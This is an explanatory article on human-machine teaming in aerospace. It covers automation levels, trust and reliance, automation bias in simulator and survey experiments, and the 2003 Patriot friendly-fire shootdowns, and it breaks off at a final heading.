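# Human-machine teaming in aerospace: AI decision aids, their operators, and where the pairing fails

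## What a human-machine team is, and how it can fail

A human-machine team is one or more people working on a task with a system that detects, advises or acts. In aerospace, the person, called the operator, may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a battle manager who directs aircraft from a command post, or an officer who selects targets. The systems range from simple decision aids, which are software that gives an operator a warning, forecast, ranking or recommended action, to combat drones that fly themselves while a pilot in another aircraft directs them.

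Armed forces and civil aviation are both investing in human-machine teams. In April 2025, the US Air Force published a doctrine note that makes human-machine teaming its approach to using artificial intelligence, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes JARVIS, an EU-funded project that is building digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports.

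Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of human-AI teaming, though they commonly require a dynamic, interdependent effort towards a shared goal. They conclude that current automation does not meet this standard. The looser definition is more useful for studying accidents, since many have involved machines that would not count as teammates under the stricter one.

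### Fixed rules and learned rules

Most of the automation that aviation has used for decades follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. An autopilot in altitude-hold mode, for example, compares the measured altitude with the selected one and uses a set formula to move the control surfaces. With machine learning, engineers instead collect examples, such as thousands of radar tracks labeled with the aircraft type, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numbers until its outputs match the labels. Engineers don't write the resulting rule, and often nobody can put it into words.

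This difference matters a lot to the people who must show that the system is safe. An engineer can read a fixed rule and check it against a specification, but to check a learned rule, the engineer mostly has to run the program on sample situations and argue that they resemble those that will occur in service.

The difference between older automation and AI is smaller for the operator, so the older accident record still matters. People find it hard to stay alert while watching a system that is nearly always right, whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned them from data. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who monitor automation are often slow to notice that they need to step in, and then need more time to work out what state the system is in. Designers have not solved overreliance or confusion about what the machine is doing in ordinary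 automation, and Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues expect both problems to recur with AI and perhaps get worse, because AI is less predictable. The older accidents are a weaker guide to how the software itself will fail. Investigators can usually trace a fixed-rule system's failure to a line in a specification, but a learned system may give a bad answer because an input is unlike its training examples.

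### Who does what

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

Two aircraft on converging paths in a controller's airspace can illustrate all four:

- Gathering: software collects the radar positions and greys out the aircraft that do not matter.
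- Analysing: it computes, from position, heading and speed, how long the pair has before they meet.
- Choosing: it proposes a new heading or altitude for one of them.
- Carrying out: it sends that instruction to the cockpit over a digital data link, so that the controller does not have to speak it by radio.

Designers can automate each function to a different degree, and their choice affects what can go wrong. If a tool only gathers and analyses information, a person must make a decision before its mistakes can affect an aircraft's movement. This offers some protection, but the controller's judgement is limited by what they can see. If the software has greyed out the wrong aircraft, a competent controller will make a sensible decision based on incomplete information.

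*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert study of automation for controllers by the US National Research Council, includes a well-known ten-level scale for automating the choice of action. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

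Levels 5 and 6 correspond to a distinction made in most debates about military and civil AI. A human in the loop (level 5) must approve each action, while a human on the loop (level 6) watches and can intervene. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does nothing, the system does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

People are also bad at the monitoring that on-the-loop supervision requires. The National Research Council listed detecting unexpected, infrequent events among controllers' known weaknesses. It rated them highly at solving problems, provided the information in front of them was accurate and stayed on the screen. Having the system solve the problems while the human watches for rare faults is therefore almost exactly the wrong division of work.

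Requiring an operator's approval does not guarantee that the operator checks the recommendation. An operator who has ten seconds, sees only the recommendation and has forty more waiting is formally in the loop, but can hardly judge whether the recommendation is sound. Whether approval works as a check depends on whether the operator has enough time, independent information and a realistic option to refuse.

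How much authority a machine gets should depend on the stakes. The National Research Council compared two routine air traffic control tasks. Handing an aircraft to the next controller has predictable consequences and little risk, so a machine can do it with little supervision. The outcome of an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, so the council wanted the choice of instruction to be less automated. Europe's aviation regulator now uses a similar test, classifying AI applications by how much authority the human keeps.

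### Trust and reliance

Trust is what the operator believes about how well the system will perform, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the operator follows the system's advice or hands it the task. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review on which much later research builds, define trust slightly differently, as an attitude that grows out of these beliefs. They treat reliance as a behaviour that trust influences but does not fully determine.

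Trust alone does not determine whether operators rely on automation. Lee and See also mention workload, the effort of switching the automation on, and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. A pilot may trust an automatic mode but have no time to engage it, and a controller may distrust a tool but have no other way to handle the traffic. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people's use of AI advice matched its correctness, and concluded that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on the advice when they should. High trust ratings in a survey of pilots are therefore weak evidence of how well the pilots and a new system perform together. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so the evidence about trained professionals is limited.

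Calibration is the match between an operator's trust in or reliance on a system and how reliable that system is in the situation at hand. If a landing aid works very well in clear air and poorly in heavy rain, a pilot who trusts it moderately in both conditions trusts it too little in clear air and too much in rain, even if that level of trust is about right on average. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in the system's capability produce only small changes in trust.

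The same goes for reliance. A good operator follows the aid when it is right and rejects its advice when it is wrong, but an overall rate of agreement does not show whether an operator does this. If an aid answers yes-or-no questions correctly two times in three, and an operator follows it two times in three, the team could be right every time or only one time in three. The first happens when the operator rejects only wrong answers, and the second when the operator rejects only correct ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is widest when the rate of reliance equals the accuracy of the aid.

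Overreliance means following or depending on a system where it is wrong or unfit for the task. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance means ignoring or switching off a system where it would have helped. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Neither the ship's navigation system nor the mill controllers used machine learning.

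Automation bias, one route to overreliance, is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. It can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not report it, as when a conflict-detection tool gives no alert and the controller does not notice two aircraft closing on each other. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when the tool reports a conflict that does not exist and the controller turns an aircraft out of a safe path and perhaps into an unsafe one.

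Such a mistake is a sign of bias if a second display showed the true situation and the controller never looked at it. If the faulty tool was the only source of information, the controller had nothing to check it against, and the fault lies in the design. Accident reports do not always distinguish these cases, although they need different remedies. More training might help the first controller but would not help the second.

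### What the pair gets right

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how these habits combine. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and the operator follows right advice 95% of the time. When the operator rejects advice, right or wrong, the operator's own decision is correct 70% of the time. The only number left to specify is how often the operator follows wrong advice.

Write *a* for the probability that the aid is right, *r* for the rate at which the operator follows right advice, *w* for the rate at which the operator follows wrong advice, and *s* for the operator's success rate after rejecting advice. The share of cases that the team gets right is then:

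**team accuracy = a × [r + (1 − r) × s] + (1 − a) × (1 − w) × s**

The part before the plus sign between the two main terms covers right advice, which the operator either follows or rejects and then gets right anyway. The part after it covers wrong advice, where the team succeeds only if the operator first rejects the advice and then decides correctly. Over 10,000 cases it works out like this:

| Correct decisions per 10,000 cases | Operator follows wrong advice 60% of the time | Operator follows wrong advice 90% of the time |
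|---|---|---|
| Aid right, operator follows | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Aid right, operator rejects but decides correctly | 315 | 315 |
| Aid wrong, operator rejects and decides correctly | 280 | 70 |
| Total | 9,145 | 8,935 |
| Team accuracy | 91.45% | 89.35% |

The aid alone would get 9,000 decisions right. The team gets 145 more right with the more sceptical operator and 65 fewer with the more credulous one. Both operators reject good advice in 450 cases and decide wrongly in 135 of them, so they improve on the aid only if they correct more than 135 of its errors. With these numbers, an operator who follows wrong advice about 81% of the time does as well as the aid alone.

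A more accurate aid makes it harder for the team to outperform the aid alone. If the aid's accuracy rises to 99% and the operator's habits stay the same, unnecessary rejections turn about 149 correct decisions in 10,000 into wrong ones. The aid gives wrong advice in only 100 of the 10,000, and an operator who rejected all of it would correct 70 of those decisions. The team therefore does worse than the aid alone, however good the operator is at spotting its mistakes, unless the operator also rejects less of the good advice.

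An operator who slightly lowers the team's average performance but catches the rare catastrophe may well be worth keeping. The formula counts every case equally, but in aviation one missed collision outweighs a great many needless turns. The calculation does show that adding a human check can make average performance worse.

The single figure of 70% also overrates the operator, because people often find the cases that the software gets wrong difficult too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, none of them from aviation. When a first person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer was right in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. With 47% in the last part of the formula, the more sceptical operator's team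 falls from 91.45% to 90.53%, barely ahead of the aid alone.

Berger and colleagues have a related formula for people who make up their own minds before they see the advice, so that they face a choice only when they disagree with it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use a simpler formula for judgements where a person who rejects the advice is right exactly when the advice is wrong. Their experiment, in which 240 people judged used-car prices, shows how a team's overall accuracy can be misleading. When the display also showed the two partial assessments behind the AI's advice, people followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Because the AI was right three times in four, overall accuracy rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, while people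 became worse at catching errors. The paper also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone, so the result in the right-hand column of the table is not unusual.

In a real control room or cockpit, nobody knows the inputs this exactly. The National Research Council urged extreme caution about precise reliability figures such as 0.997. Such figures are highly uncertain, reliability is hardest to estimate for the human and the software, and analysts miss some events entirely. The council gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's radar approach control centre with a backhoe.

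Three questions are worth asking of any human-machine team, civil or military. First, which of the four functions does the machine perform, and what happens if the operator does nothing? Second, what evidence supports the pairing? In particular, has anyone measured the human and the machine working together under realistic conditions, or only tested the software and asked the operators whether they liked it? Third, how does the team fail, or how could it fail, and does the operator have the time and information to prevent it?

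## Simulator experiments on pilots who follow automated advice

In a flight simulator, researchers can make an aid fail on purpose and record how the operator responds. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran the best-known experiments of this kind in the 1990s. The automation used fixed scripts, not machine learning, and the experimenters decided in advance when it would be wrong.

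### The false engine fire

In one experiment, pilots used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials, flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Their displays were very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The crew alerting system, which detects faults and displays messages about them, gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire.

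Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An accident investigator who asks a crew whether they cross-checked a warning may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

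The other indicators were in the same cockpit, so the pilots could have checked them quickly before shutting down the engine. If checking took a long time, shutting down first might be safer, because an airliner can fly on with one engine shut down, while a real fire that the crew ignores could destroy it. The pilots rejected this reasoning on the questionnaire, although they may have been giving the textbook answer by then.

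The equipment also makes a difference. Aviation Today describes an experiment by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment. One plausible reason is that a paper checklist makes the pilot look at the instruments again.

### What the aid adds and what it costs

The engine-fire flights had no comparison group without the alerting system. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that included such a group, but tested 80 undergraduates instead of pilots. Each student completed eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red.

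Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was correct 88 times, gave no alert six times, and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
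| Aid gives no alert (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other results from the total. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

The aid improved the students' performance overall but made it much worse when the aid failed. Students without the aid missed 3% of the six events that it did not announce, while students with it missed 41%. The comparison shows that the aid caused most of these omission errors. Students with the aid also followed its six wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the gauges or the map in front of them showed the error. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

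Their total of 88.7 is almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone. On average, the students added almost nothing by checking the aid, even though their instruments were always right.

The students underestimated the aid, so blind faith does not explain their errors. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed about 81%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, notes that people often underestimate imperfect automation. Doubting the aid did not always keep students from pressing the button, but those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who said it let them offload responsibility made more.

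### Second crew members and accountability

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second crew member would help, using 144 more students in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. She also varied their training. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, told another that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The word "Verify" appeared with every instruction for half of the participants.

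The second person, the word "Verify" and the order to check made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Only teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors, from 3.84 out of six in the group told that they could check to 2.59. Those taught still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and their omission errors did not fall.

The co-pilots in this experiment also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties. A second person who only watched the gauges might have caught more errors. However, Skitka reports that crews in a parallel two-pilot NASA simulation also showed automation bias. That simulation had no solo pilots for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot reduced errors.

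Accountability had looked like a more promising remedy. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested it on two groups and linked the benefit to participants who felt accountable. When Mosier and colleagues tried to impose accountability on glass-cockpit pilots, it had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had tried to make them accountable.

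That second result may arise because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, an airline memo reminding everyone of their responsibilities would change very little.

### Delegating a task and complying with a prompt

The 1990s experiments mostly tested whether people obey an instruction. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory of when pilots choose to hand a whole task to the automation. The participants were 17 active-duty Army aviators, all but one of them men, with an average age of 39 and about 2,200 flight hours each.

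Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four jobs at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. An on-screen panel let them automate any of the four. The automation was again scripted and did not use machine learning. It was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

Ranes and colleagues distinguished delegation, in which the pilot switched on the automation unprompted, from compliance, in which the pilot switched it on after an on-screen prompt. The prompt appeared when performance on a task fell below a threshold. The researchers measured reliance by how long the automation stayed on.

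How often the aviators delegated depended on the task. Over four trials, the 17 aviators had 68 opportunities to delegate each task. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so delegating them frees more attention for other tasks.

Compliance depended on workload, which the aviators rated on a sliding scale during the trials. The average rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Compliance did not vary significantly with the type of task. Accepting help is a sensible way to cope with a heavy workload, but it also means that the aviators used the automation when they had the least attention to spare for checking its work.

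Delegation was associated with longer use of the automation than compliance was (statistical model coefficients of 0.31 and 0.19). Ranes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that operators keep using automation they chose themselves. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a prompt appeared only after performance had declined, when less of the trial remained.

Each additional 10% of task time with the automation switched on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. The automation did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators kept monitoring the tasks they had handed over to it. The students in Skitka's study also found their task as hard with the aid as without it. Age and flight hours did not predict scores. Only two aviators played video games for 5 to 15 hours a week, and they scored about six points higher than those who played less.

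The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation before the trials, and another about their trust in this automation after each trial. Aviators who scored higher on the first tended to score higher on the second, but neither score predicted how much they delegated to the automation or complied with it.

This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, because a pilot handling several tasks at once may rely on automation that they do not much trust.

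But 17 people is a small sample for showing that a relationship is absent. A simple correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. It is good evidence that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what pilots do, but much weaker evidence that trust has no effect.

The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, so their reliance was not calibrated to its reliability. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research that an aid may become worse than no aid when its reliability falls below roughly 70–75%. By that standard, the less reliable version was close to useless. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to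 notice the difference.

Ranes and colleagues measured how long the automation was on but did not report whether the pilots took over when it made mistakes, so their results cannot show how much of the reliance was overreliance.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Knowledge might predict reliance even if trust does not. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They used an online survey experiment rather than a flight simulator, but the task came from military aviation. Participants decided from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile.

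After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. No AI was involved, and the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation would be right.

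Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from the "AI". The chance rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

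The curve appears in their data, but a rate of switching, like any overall rate of agreement, does not measure automation bias directly, because a lower rate could mean either better judgement or more stubbornness. One supplementary result points towards better judgement. Among people with little confidence in their own ability at the task, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

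There are two other reasons for caution. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both AI quiz questions correctly, so the survey included very few people with real expertise. The average respondent also got just 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. The estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% when only rounds with wrong advice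 are counted and differences between the groups are adjusted for.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people turn down good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably much too high. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it should have been right in about half of them, or 258. They count 229 rejections of correct advice, which is nearly nine in ten of those 258 rounds. Since the cadets had scored 77% in practice, in many of these "rejections" the cadet must have already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

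The cadets' resistance to wrong advice looks sturdier, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they were much better at the task than the public, who scored 52% in practice. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did and well into the chatbot boom. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. In the same analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the analysis does not support the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. It tested only for a straight-line relationship, however, so it does not refute the earlier curve.

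### Explanations, displayed confidence and deciding first

Recent evidence that explanations help people spot an aid's bad advice is weak, and most of it comes from outside aviation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on high-stakes decisions, neither written nor visual explanations made people significantly better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Showing people the AI's past performance seemed to make them follow it more even when it was wrong, as the extra detail did in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

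Displaying the AI's confidence worked better in *Engaging with AI*, where people relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. That can only happen if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the West Point experiment, the label describing how well the source of the advice had been tested had no connection to whether the advice was right. Cadets still switched their answers nearly twice as often when the source was labelled as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6%), while the label made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues read this as good calibration. It would be with an honest label, but in this experiment the cadets who heeded the label gained nothing.

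Training has the most direct support, from Skitka's work with students, but its effect was modest and limited to commission errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti concluded that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Skitka's "Verify" label was meant to do this but failed, probably because people can ignore a word on a screen without consequence.

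A system that withholds its advice until the operator has answered is harder to ignore. Everyone in the aircraft-identification experiments answered first, and the public then followed wrong AI advice an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%, compared with 65% for Skitka's students. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and Skitka's students were doing several things at once. Some of the survey respondents had also already given the wrong answer, so the wrong advice left them nothing to switch to. None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the advice first, which would settle whether the order matters.

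Deciding first also takes time. The survey respondents had 7 to 10 seconds for a first answer, which might be acceptable for identifying a distant aircraft but not for avoiding a nearby one.

### Students, short sessions and planted failures

Much of this evidence comes from students and members of the public, who may rely on automation more than professionals do. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people recruited online were wrong 76% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and tutors 66%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with help from a simulated AI. Inexperienced readers were 80% accurate when its suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

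Experience helps, but not nearly enough to dismiss the student results, since the pilots in the engine-fire experiment did no better than Skitka's students. Studies of students cannot show how professionals behave in a job they know well, with procedures, colleagues and a licence to lose. An estimate such as 65% is best read as proof that the error is common under some conditions, not as a forecast for airline crews.

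Short sessions probably make people look more careful than they would be after years of use. A pilot might become complacent after a decade without a false fire warning, but Skitka's students spent only a little over an hour on their trials, and the Army aviators spent about 20 minutes.

The failure rate is the most artificial feature. Skitka's aid failed in 12 of 100 events, the mammogram system in 12 of 40 cases, and the advice in the aircraft-identification surveys about half the time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with 35 clinicians, made a quarter of its recommendations wrong and noted that earlier studies had used the same rate. Researchers use such high rates because they would need an enormous number of sessions to observe a single mistake by an aid that failed once in 10,000 uses.

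Frequent automation failures in an experiment make people warier, so the results may understate how often an operator would follow a rare piece of bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

They also make the aid look worse overall than it would be in service. In Skitka's experiment, the aid raised the students' success rate by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 51 points when it failed. If those effects held at other failure rates, the aid would improve average performance as long as it failed in fewer than about one event in five. At one failure in 100, students with the aid would get about 12 more events right per 100 than students without it, compared with five more in the experiment. A reliable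 aid can therefore be well worth having even though its users are bad at catching its mistakes, provided none of those mistakes is catastrophic.

Real failures also don't occur at random, unlike the errors in the aircraft-identification surveys. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of simulated collision avoidance between ships, used a more realistic design in which the aid made more errors on harder problems. People tend to struggle with the same problems, as Berger and colleagues found, so an operator who catches randomly planted errors in a simulator may be worse at catching those that occur in service.

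## Air-defence crews and the Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Both times, the system had reported an enemy missile, and the crew had a minute or less to decide whether the report was right.

### What a Patriot crew sees and does

In a Patriot battery, two soldiers sat side by side at radar screens in a truck-mounted control station. The computer followed each object the radar detected as a "track" and compared its location, speed and electronic emissions with set criteria. It also sent a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder was supposed to answer automatically. A symbol on the screen then showed the crew how the computer had classified the track. Engineers had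 written all of these rules in advance, and the system did not use machine learning.

In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats, but the crew are in the loop and must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, they are on the loop, and the system fires unless they stop it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where tracks are more crowded and ambiguous, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

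### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the British board of inquiry's findings.

The battery crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. The programmed criteria for identifying such missiles covered the many types available worldwide and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

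The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not use it without knowing about the fault. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as another contributing factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

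The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. The board thought access to that picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi weapons or false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

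### The F/A-18

After this loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the control system in automatic mode. The system could then engage a track only after someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays US Central Command's summary of what happened next. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same supposed missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the track was a missile.

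The officer directing the engagement at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Central Command described the order simply as one to launch two missiles.

The two accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command said that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a missile that did not exist. The interceptor's own seeker searched for that missile and found White's aircraft. The disagreement may be impossible to settle because, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded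 with the battalion before the shooting.

These soldiers had seen false tracks before. Before the invasion, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

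An operator could press a tab to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft. In White's case, the battery fired before anyone had checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery was ordered to fire at the second F/A-18, whose symbol had also changed to a missile's. That battery's officers had more time, and they examined the flight data and held their fire. The same check might not have saved White, because if Hawley is right about the false track, the computer may have shown a missile's speed.

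### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Even a very accurate system would have been dangerous in this airspace, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement.

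Write *F* for the number of friendly flights, *e* for the share of them that the system mistakes for missiles, and *M* for the number of real missiles. If the system recognises every real missile, then:

**share of "missiles" that are friendly aircraft = (F × e) / (F × e + M)**

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Expected number of mistakes | Share of "missiles" that are friendly |
|---|---|---|
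| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

A system that classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly would therefore be wrong four out of five times when it reported a missile. The nine engagements leave out six missiles that crews let go because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Adding them lowers the middle figure from 31% to 21%, which is still alarming.

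The actual record shows the same pattern. Patriot crews shot down two of the 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but those two made up 18% of their 11 engagements. The system's error rate was higher than the shootings alone indicate, because crews did not fire at every false track. Riggs puts the number of false missile tracks in the hundreds.

Counting each flight once also makes the task look easier than it was. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, and several could observe the same aircraft. If every unit had observed every flight, they would have had 2.46 million chances to make a mistake. The true number was lower, but the Defense Science Board thought the possible observations numbered in the millions.

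IFF can greatly reduce the danger when it works. Suppose one friendly flight in 100 matches the criteria for a missile, and IFF independently fails on one flight in 100. Both problems would then affect about four of the 41,000 flights. If IFF failed on one flight in ten, they would affect 41. These rates are hypothetical, but the Defense Science Board concluded that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises.

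Crews still had reason to take missile symbols seriously. The first missile a Patriot battery intercepted in the war threatened an area with 4,000 soldiers, and intelligence officers had warned of chemical warheads. A 30% chance of hitting a friendly aircraft might be worth taking if the alternative was to let a missile land. But that risk would also justify spending a few seconds on any check that could tell a missile from an aircraft.

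### Trained to trust, then asked to supervise

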